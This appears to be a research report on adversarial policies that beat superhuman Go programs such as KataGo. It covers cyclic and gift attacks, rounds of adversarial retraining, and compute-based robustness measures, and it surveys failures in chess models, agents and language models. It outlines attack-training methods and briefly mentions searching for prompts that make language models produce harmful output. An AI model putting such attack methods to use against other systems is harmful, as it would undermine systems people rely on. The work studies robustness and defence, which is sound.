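Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary from May 2023 further, this time against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, the adversary was winning 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a longer and larger loop than before. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the training to save money on computing.

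The larger loop also worked against the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits, the adversary using it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. KataGo therefore already had this weakness in December, and the positions added in February had fixed a different one.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the earlier programs by hand, tried the new attacks on the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying the retrained cyclic attack at 512 visits. In that win, his final threat against the loop also had another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the capture. He found the larger loop much easier to copy and won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

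### The gift attack

The gift attack does not use a cyclic group. Tseng and colleagues found it by taking an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use cyclic groups and training it against the December 2023 network.

The training nearly went wrong because the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which could favour a player who would have lost if the game had continued. At one point 59% of games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the figure to 22%, and penalising them more heavily than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

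The finished attack relies on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In this simplified example, the top row is the edge of the board. The black stones belong to a group that White has surrounded, and the white stones on the right are safe.

```
X a O b O
X X X O O
```

In the gift attack, KataGo plays White and could protect the stone between *a* and *b* by playing at *b*, but it plays at *a* instead. The two white stones now share one liberty, at *b*, so Black plays there and captures both. If White recaptured by playing where the first stone stood, the board would return to the exact position before White played at *a*. The ordinary ko rule allows this because it forbids only an immediate return to the position before the opponent's last move, but superko forbids it. Black can then fill the middle point and gain an eye at *a*, which may bring a dead group back to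 life.

KataGo would gain nothing from giving away the two stones even without superko, because the recapture would only restore the original position. It had also trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks any move that superko forbids. But the mark appears only after Black has captured the two stones, too late to prevent the mistake.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, David Wu reported that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule in the input. He pointed out that the choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move, and that similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games because the moves come in a different order. His best guess is that the network generalised from the harmless cases. Older KataGo networks misjudge the positions too, so the weakness probably did not come from the training on cyclic positions.

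Search fixes this mistake more easily than the cyclic one because the trouble is only two or three moves ahead. The attack's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Even so, 512 visits is well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman.

Pelrine could carry out the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. For the attack to work, KataGo has to rate the area highly enough to play there but not search it closely enough to detect the capture. The trained adversary can apparently balance these two conditions better than a person can. A cyclic attack is easier in this respect because it works better when KataGo searches less near the loop.

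### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each repair by KataGo's developers targeted attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated attack and defence over many rounds, hoping to run out of new attacks to fix. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

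KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. That is more than 200 times the share of cyclic positions that KataGo's developers had started with. Such a large share would be hard to justify for a general-purpose Go program, but the researchers were willing to give up some ordinary strength.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained with in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. At 16 or more visits, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely won every game against them, even though they were very weak players by ordinary standards.

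The adversaries kept finding new cyclic attacks, which differed mainly in the stones inside the loop: a small living group in the first round, a very large group in the second, shapes with kos in the seventh and eighth, and a small diamond in the ninth. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

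After nine rounds, the final version of KataGo played the last adversary, which it had not trained against, and two others that the researchers had developed separately.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
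| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The last of the nine adversaries succeeded against KataGo at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained against it at no more than 512. It also won games against a network it had not trained against, the December 2023 network from KataGo's official training, winning 66% at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

The atari adversary is the better test of what the nine rounds had achieved, because its training made no use of the intermediate versions of KataGo or of the adversaries that had attacked them. It started from the same early version as the gift attack but still arrived at a cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a loop that includes bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap:

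```
O . O
O . O
```

This connection is normally secure because if Black plays at one of the two empty points, White plays at the other. The adversary surrounds the loop, leaves many of its own stones in atari, and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo should capture one of the stones in atari, but it connects instead, and the adversary captures the entire loop on its next move.

Training for the stalling adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. It is called "stalling" because it passes on its first few moves, which gives KataGo several free turns.

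These two adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the extra search explained their wins by reducing the search of both adversaries and of the gift attack. With 64 visits per move, the three adversaries won between 55% and 91% of games, and with no search they still won 13% to 29%.

Both of the separately trained adversaries almost always lost at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds provided some protection. The rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the original 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, an estimated gap of 107 Elo points. Its estimated rating of 5,017 was still far above any human's. Part of the drop in strength may be due to shortcuts in the training, which used only one set of rules and left out several of KataGo's usual methods for varying its games.

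### Replacing the convolutional network

Training on attacks could be the wrong remedy if the network's design causes the problem. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network miscounts a loop's liberties because it passes information only between neighbouring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can combine information from any two parts of its input in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues built a vision transformer, a type designed for images, and had it divide the board into two-by-two patches of points.

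The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer for 563 GPU-days, only on self-play games by it and smaller transformers. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same amount of computation per move. They estimate that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536. A version with 65,536 visits, somewhat weakened by running its search in 64 parallel threads, ranked as high as ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after mishandling the Flying Dagger opening, as early versions of KataGo had.

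The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits, even though it had never trained against a transformer. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack. He found this the easiest of his attacks on the repaired or redesigned programs.

For this attack, the extra training alone took nearly three quarters as much compute as training the transformer, which is a small network by KataGo's standards. The experiment is better evidence about what causes the weakness than about how much compute it takes to exploit it.

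For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in a similar way. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and stayed that way. At equal playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly harder to beat.

The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to analyse a loop that covers much of the board, but tests on smaller boards make this explanation less likely. If depth were the main problem, the transformer should be much safer on small boards, yet it was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. The researchers also built an 11-by-11 position that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer wrongly estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate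 fell to a correct 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

### A hybrid network

In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result with a network that alternates between convolutional layers, which handle local fighting, and transformer layers, which combine information from the whole board.

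One study trained a purely convolutional network and a convolutional-transformer hybrid with the same number of blocks on a million games between strong amateurs. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings taken from the adversary's published games, all of which already contained a loop. The adversary won 70.44% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid's loss rate ranged from zero in one opening to 50% in another. In the final version of the study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the hybrid was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

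Wu and colleagues also had each network predict who would own the points on the board at the end of these games, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0 for every point would give an error of about 1, so the convolutional network was often confidently wrong. The hybrid was much less confidently wrong, but on average it was no more accurate than predicting 0 for every point.

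The experiment shows that network design can greatly affect how well a known attack works, but nobody retrained the adversary against the hybrid, so we can't conclude that the hybrid is robust. The May 2023 KataGo network beat the original adversary in 94% of games without search, but lost almost half its games to a retrained one even with 4,096 visits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid may be vulnerable to other kinds of attack and leave the search for them to future work.

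Tests of other systems also suggest that an attack built for one defence is a poor test of another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning programs against 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings. The most damaging 5% of attacks overlapped very little from one defence to another, so the paper recommends tuning attacks separately for each defence.

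### How much harder the attacks became

A defence that does not stop every attack can still be useful if it makes attacks difficult. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this difficulty either by the computing needed to train an attack or by how much the victim benefits from extra search.

Training-compute robustness is the least computing that anyone would need to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate:

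```
R(victim, p) = min compute to train an adversary
               that wins at least 1 − p of its games
```

The adversary may not use more compute per move than the victim does. The larger cyclic attack took 3,671 GPU-days to train and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. That network's robustness at *p* = 0.25 is therefore at most 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train the network. An experiment can only give an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that takes less compute to train.

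At *p* = 0.5, the measure cannot exceed the compute used to train the victim, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half its games against the victim. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights needs no training to reach 50%, so the measure is more informative when the attacker has only gray-box access.

By this measure the repairs helped only a little. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97% of its games. The larger cyclic attack needed 3,671 to win 75%, and the last adversary of the nine rounds needed 7,337 to win 59%. KataGo's training had also come to require more compute in the meantime, so the attack on the May 2024 network still used about a tenth as much compute as training the network itself. An attacker who already has an older adversary can use much less, since that attack took 293 GPU-days of extra training.

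At low visit counts, the repaired programs were not clearly harder to attack. The atari adversary won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it gets more computing power for each move. A robust program should be able to correct its mistakes if it has time to check them. Tseng and colleagues compared each adversary with a copy of the victim limited to 512 visits. The repaired programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat these copies. Extra search helped them much more against the gift and atari attacks.

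Judging by the win rates, the strongest attacks in the two tables above lost roughly 120 to 280 Elo points when KataGo's visits rose sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536. That is 30 to 70 points for each doubling of search. According to an estimate on the website of KataGo's training project, a doubling of speed is worth around 150 to 250 points in games between its networks. Those games use only hundreds of visits per move, where extra search helps most, so the true gap between the two rates is smaller than these figures suggest.

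### The low cost of defending against a known attack

The most hopeful result from the nine rounds is that defence took far less compute than attack. Training KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary in 8 GPU-days, and the next adversary took 1,195 to train. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy".

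Tseng and colleagues infer that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but producing that collection would be difficult. Each adversary in their experiment took an average of 568 GPU-days to train, so training about 73 would take as much compute as all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. Nobody knows whether 73 would be enough, and the nine they trained were all variations on one idea.

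The figures also show an advantage for defenders only after an attack is known. KataGo's developers were able to fix the weakness behind the gift attack within months because the researchers had told them about it. If an attacker kept a new method secret, the developers would not know to defend against it.

### Possible causes and untested remedies

After the transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues mainly suspected AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on groups that form loops.

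That would explain why the weakness appeared, but not why it survived so much training on cyclic positions. The second problem is poor generalisation. If Wu is right that KataGo has many separate flaws in fights over loops, it learns a small part of a very large family of positions from each repair, and the next adversary finds a part it has not learned.

Nobody appears to have tested the proposed remedies against these attacks in Go. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activity inside a network during training instead of searching for real inputs that make it fail. If it worked for Go, it could replace some of the adversary training, which takes a lot of computation. But these disturbances may not correspond to any position an opponent could create, so a network trained to resist them might still lose to an actual attack.

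Another possible repair is to train a population of different players instead of one. The PSRO method repeatedly adds a player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones, much like fictitious play. The nine rounds did part of this by accident, because KataGo's training data kept the games from all earlier rounds, which probably helped it keep beating old adversaries. PSRO would do this systematically and might discover the cyclic attack without help. But each step would require training a new player to beat the others, which was the most computationally demanding part of the nine rounds.

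DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, uses a learning method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium directly, without a growing population of agents. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so Go is not necessarily too large for the method. But strong play in Stratego does not establish that a program is hard to exploit.

A program could also keep learning while someone is attacking it. This might work for a program that runs only on its owner's servers, where the owner can watch for repeated attempts to exploit it. This would help KataGo less, because anyone can download a copy and train against it in private.

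### Networks released since the last test

The May 2024 network is the most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of a later one. KataGo had begun releasing a larger, stronger type of network that month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to attack it.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its training site lists a strong new network from March 2026 and an even larger one from April. By mid-2026, the official training run had accumulated about 37% more data than the May 2024 network had trained on. More recently, KataGo released networks based on transformers. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that these networks have made its analysis significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

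The new networks' greater strength is a poor reason to assume they are safe, since the May 2024 network was stronger than the 2022 one and still lost most of its games to a retrained adversary. The earlier transformer's failure is also weak evidence that they are vulnerable, because it was a small network that had never trained on the prepared cyclic positions. Finding out whether the new networks are safe would require training an adversary against them.

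## Evidence from other games and from language models

All the superhuman programs in the attacks described so far play Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong systems in other games. Self-play ought to have made KataGo harder to exploit than most AI systems. But a game of Go lasts for hundreds of moves on a large board, so an attacker has plenty of time and room to build a strange position.

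### Three kinds of failure

When an AI system fails at something easy, an opponent may have constructed the failure, ordinary use may have turned it up, or the system may simply be inconsistent. Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails in situation *x*:

```
ordinary failure    = average of f(x) over the situations users bring
constructed failure = highest f(x) that an opponent can bring about
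inconsistency       = average of f(x) × (1 − f(x))
```

Inconsistency is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails in a given situation, and highest if it fails half the time.

These measures can differ greatly for the same system. Suppose a program has a random 2% chance of getting any question wrong. It is slightly inconsistent, but an opponent gains nothing by choosing the questions. Against KataGo, an opponent could gain a lot by choosing the positions. Loops rarely caused it trouble in ordinary games, but it lost to the cyclic adversary nearly every time, which also means it was quite consistent.

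### Trained opponents

The method behind the KataGo attack comes from work on simulated robots. In 2020, several researchers, including Adam Gleave, later a lead author on the KataGo study, trained opponents to defeat simulated humanoids by moving around in the same environment. The humanoids performed below human level, so their defeats don't show whether greater skill would have protected them.

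Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked stronger programs in the same year. They trained opponents against their own versions of AlphaZero for Go and chess, using a search similar to the one used in the KataGo attack.

The Go attack worked however much the victim searched, although the exploit took much longer to find when the victim searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues cite figures from a 2022 version of the study, in which the attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. They estimate that, at 800 visits, AlphaZero played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

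According to the 2020 version, the attacker won by playing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, and the computer counted the dead stones as if they were alive. AlphaZero's network rated passing as so unlikely that the search hardly examined it until the end of the game, and the network then wrongly evaluated the result as a certain win. In one case, the search lowered this estimate to 0.23, but AlphaZero passed anyway because the search had already visited that move so many times.

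This is much like the pass attack on KataGo, and the same objection about scoring applies. It confirms that a second strong Go program had a weakness of this kind, but not whether such weaknesses are specific to Go.

The chess result is more relevant, but mostly negative. The attack beat an early version of the chess program, trained for 50,000 steps, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won by chance and so had no wins to learn from. The KataGo attack avoided this problem with its curriculum.

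The failed attack is therefore poor evidence that chess programs are safe. The victim was also far weaker than the best of them. With search, it could beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at level 5 but no higher.

### Prepared positions

Other researchers have looked for situations that a system handles badly, whether or not an opponent could reach them through play. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real Go games and added one or two stones that should not affect the best move. In one example, KataGo can kill a group of white stones with a single move. After the researchers add one stone of each colour elsewhere, KataGo instead saves four of its own stones and gives up far more territory.

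To make sure that the added stones were meaningless, Lan and colleagues used a stronger search, with 800 visits, and checked that each stone changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would. They also required the stones to lie inside one player's territory, where people can easily recognise a wasted move. Because the stronger search could share the victim's blind spot, they made it consider the move that had been best before they added the stones.

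The attack, using two added stones, found a losing move in 58% of a set of self-play games when KataGo used 50 visits, and in over 90% when the tested programs played without search. Amateur players checked a sample and agreed that the program's move was obviously inferior in 90% of cases. The method also worked on half of the positions tested in NoGo, a related game that forbids captures.

Wang and colleagues object that the positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so the added stones make it look as though KataGo has just wasted a turn. Its mistake may partly be a reaction to this odd history. Lan and colleagues, in turn, raised the familiar objection to the pass attack, about how the games were scored.

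Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell and each of several reference players, stores a difficult situation with the ball in that cell. It then repeatedly alters a stored situation and measures how much better the reference player does than TiZero from there. If the gap has grown, the new situation replaces the old one. This produces a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch, including one that involves the offside rule.

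Both methods find situations where f(x) is high, but an opponent must also be able to create them. Creating Lan's positions would require KataGo's cooperation. In football, it would depend on how the other team can move the ball and the players. A search over starting positions does not test this.

### Chess models that break the rules

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess-playing networks against hostile, random and cooperative opponents. Comparing the results makes it possible to tell failures that a hostile opponent sets up from those that happen anyway. Like small language models, the networks learn to predict the next move from written lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. A failure is an illegal move, so the test measures whether a network has learned the rules, not how well it plays.

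The researchers trained 24 models on six collections of games. On test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, which is nearly perfect by the usual measure. An adversary then played White against the models, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against the models trained on ten million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% to 99% of games.

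A model trained on 16 million games between people seemed much safer, until the researchers replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The table shows how often this model eventually made an illegal move:

| How White chose its moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves first | 40 random moves first | 60 random moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own favourite legal move | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
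| at random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| to provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

After a familiar opening, the adversary did only moderately better than an opponent that played the model's own favourite moves, so many of these failures were ordinary ones. Even a tiny chance of error on each move adds up over a long game, and many models became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. After an unusual opening, the adversary did far better than either of the other opponents. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had looked safe because its moves tend to bring games back to positions like those it trained on.

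They also measured the effect of randomness. In the games above, the model always played its most probable move. When it instead chose at random among its four most probable options at each step, its failure rate after a familiar opening rose from 29% to 62% with White playing the model's own favourite moves, but only to 65% against the adversary. With this much randomness, the adversary added little to the failure rate.

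This is the closest parallel to the KataGo attack outside Go, because the opponent wins through legal moves and the models fail in a way a beginner would avoid. But the models are small, do not search, and are not superhuman at chess.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current language models are far more capable. The most detailed test of how they handle easy tasks is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

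The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers to each of the four questions in a family, drawn at random from the six, are all correct:

```
score for a question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
score for a family   = product of its four question scores
```

Here *c* is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. If a model gets one of the 24 answers for a family wrong, one question scores 5/15 and the others score 1. The family score is then a third, although 96% of the answers were correct.

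The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the family score. The table shows one of the five from OpenAI and one from Google, with two lower-ranked models for comparison:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
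| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The two middle columns show whether a model gets a question wrong only sometimes or every time. GPT-6 Luna scores much higher when it needs only one correct answer out of four than when it needs all four, so it often gets the same question right on one try and wrong on another. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same either way. Its few failures are mostly on questions it gets wrong every time, so asking again would not reveal them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions it sometimes did.

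Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the models answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked a changed detail. One of the 18 language models under test assigned these causes. A second model agreed on 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception.

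More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Similarly, extra search did not reliably correct KataGo's misjudgment of loops.

### How the choice of questions shapes the result

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied the same rule to the variants, using seven models. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable system. The exam therefore contains only questions that some model had already got wrong, so its scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general.

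An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose one easy question in 20 would pass this filter, and a model fails 3% of the time on those and never on the rest. Its failure rate on all easy questions would be 0.15%.

The filter is also easier to pass than it sounds. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers, so a question that each model gets wrong only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of being selected. Such a question would look like a weakness during selection but cause few failures in the exam.

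Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the failures are not simply repeats of those used to select the questions. The newer models may still share weaknesses with the models used for selection. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined.

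People also did less well than the description of the questions suggests. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Even on these, people's answers were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody tested people repeatedly on all the variants, but a person with this accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time if their errors were independent and equally likely on every question. The exam therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models by its strictest measure.

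People and models found different types of question hard. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on vision, while models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A question's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

### Repeated runs and small changes

Two other studies from 2026 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistance and customer service. They repeated each task five times and measured consistency like this, where *p* is the share of successful runs:

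```
consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks
```

This equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it measures consistency alone. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 on it, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

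The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models did noticeably worse, even though most of them coped well when the researchers made tools fail. The rewordings imitate the variety of ordinary use, and the study deliberately leaves out adversarial attacks.

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 54 programming problems and made small, random changes to the surrounding code that did not affect what it does. Some changes were routine, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others added useless code, including functions that never run but whose names match words in the problem description.

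A failure on the rewritten code could be due to chance, so the researchers ran each agent repeatedly on both versions and compared the average success rates. They tested 16 combinations of model, agent software and problem set. The success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the combinations. Most of the drop came from a few problems.

The rewriting program chose its changes at random and did not learn from the agents' failures. Mahmud and colleagues point out that an opponent who picked the most harmful versions could only do more damage, so their figures are a lower limit on the failure an opponent could deliberately cause.

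### How far the Go result carries over

Opponents have also deliberately caused failures outside Go, in simulated robots and chess-playing sequence models, while following the rules. But none of these victims was superhuman, and the one attempt on a chess program that uses search worked only against an early version. These experiments therefore only partly answer the objection that Wang and colleagues raised. They show that Go programs are not alone in having such weaknesses, but leave open whether the strongest programs in other games would lose to a trained opponent as badly as KataGo did.

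Evidence from language models supports a different part of the Go result, that systems able to do very difficult work still fail at some things most people find easy. Even the top-ranked models did so in late 2026. Models from different developers can also share a failure, as Go programs shared a vulnerability to the cyclic attack.

The failures in Humanity's First Exam seem less systematic than KataGo's. A model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others, and in most of the families that the better models failed, only one question gave them trouble. KataGo, by contrast, misjudges loops of many shapes and sizes, so an attacker can learn a general method and use it repeatedly. A single question that a model always fails is less useful to an opponent, unless the opponent can ask that exact question.

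Some researchers search for inputs that make language models fail. Samvelyan's thesis applies a method similar to the football search, keeping and altering the prompts that succeed, and researchers have used it to test Meta's Llama 3 models. The goal of much of this work is to make a model produce something harmful, which is different from finding easy tasks it can't do. The closest equivalent of the KataGo experiment would be to train an attacker against one fixed language model and reward it for finding easy questions that the model reliably gets wrong. Humanity's First Exam did not involve training an attacker, so a model's 2% failure rate on it is not an upper limit on how often such an attacker could make the model fail.

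## Studies of whether people can predict where an AI system will fail

An amateur who sees one of the loops of stones that KataGo lost can usually tell how to save it. To prevent the loss, the amateur would also have to know in advance that KataGo is about to blunder. Tseng and colleagues apply a definition of "human-robust" to Go programs that distinguishes between these two abilities.

### The all-knowing observer

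Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person would reliably do better. Ordinary skill, an idea from patent law, means normal knowledge of a field without genius. A stricter or looser test could use a world champion or a beginner instead.

The table shows why somebody other than the player has to choose the moment.

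| Who chooses when to take over | What they know | What a better result would require |
|---|---|---|
| the player, during the game | only the game so far | foreseeing the blunder, or outplaying the program throughout |
| the player, after the game | how the game went | remembering which move failed |
| the observer | everything, but tells the player nothing | ordinary skill at that moment |

Almost any superhuman program would pass if players chose for themselves during the game, even if it blundered badly in places nobody knew about. But if they chose afterwards, almost none would pass, because people can use hindsight to avoid mistakes that no ordinary player could have recognised at the time.

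The definition also has to specify which opponents count. Otherwise no program could meet it, because someone could imagine an opponent that resigns when it detects a human but is otherwise unbeatable.

None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested is human-robust. They judge that an amateur could make the right decisions against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time", because the saving moves are so simple. This is an expert's assessment of the positions. Real amateurs who were suddenly given control might guess that something was wrong, so a fair trial would also have to hand over control at harmless moments.

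A real overseer has no such observer to help. They must either foresee the failure or be better than the system everywhere, in which case they would hardly need it. In the game where KataGo missed its last chance on move 189, a player able to find the saving move would first have had to pick out that position from the roughly 150 where KataGo was to move, while KataGo's estimate showed it winning easily. In years of public use, nobody had found a reason to watch for loops.

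### Predicting a language model's answers

The Go researchers did not ask players to predict where KataGo would fail. Such a test is easy to run with language models, because people can guess which questions a model will get right and anyone can check their guesses.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players see a question and state the probability that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, answers it correctly. The game scores them with the same logarithmic penalty that Wang and colleagues used for KataGo's confidence. Carlini points out to players that leaving every forecast at 50% guarantees an average penalty of 0.69, and that some people do worse.

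*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did only slightly better than random guessing in this game. The players were volunteers and Carlini chose the questions, so the result may not apply to the questions people ask in their own work.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ran a more controlled survey of how people generalise from what they have seen. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

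For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused the survey on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted the changes fairly well, which means that people generalise in consistent ways. It also predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

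The researchers then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models, using this score:

```
score = average of [y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)]
        ÷ average of [y + α × (1 − y)]
```

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability of success that people would expect. The weight α reflects how much a wrong answer matters. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer has an α of 99, while someone who needs only 50% has an α of 1. The table gives the scores of three of the models, where higher is better:

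| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can cause more harm in high-stakes uses, because its successes make people overconfident.

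The ranking at 99% is weak evidence for this because the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think. The low level of all the scores is stronger evidence. With an α of 99, wrong answers carry so much weight that the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people would expect a success rate of roughly 62% on those questions.

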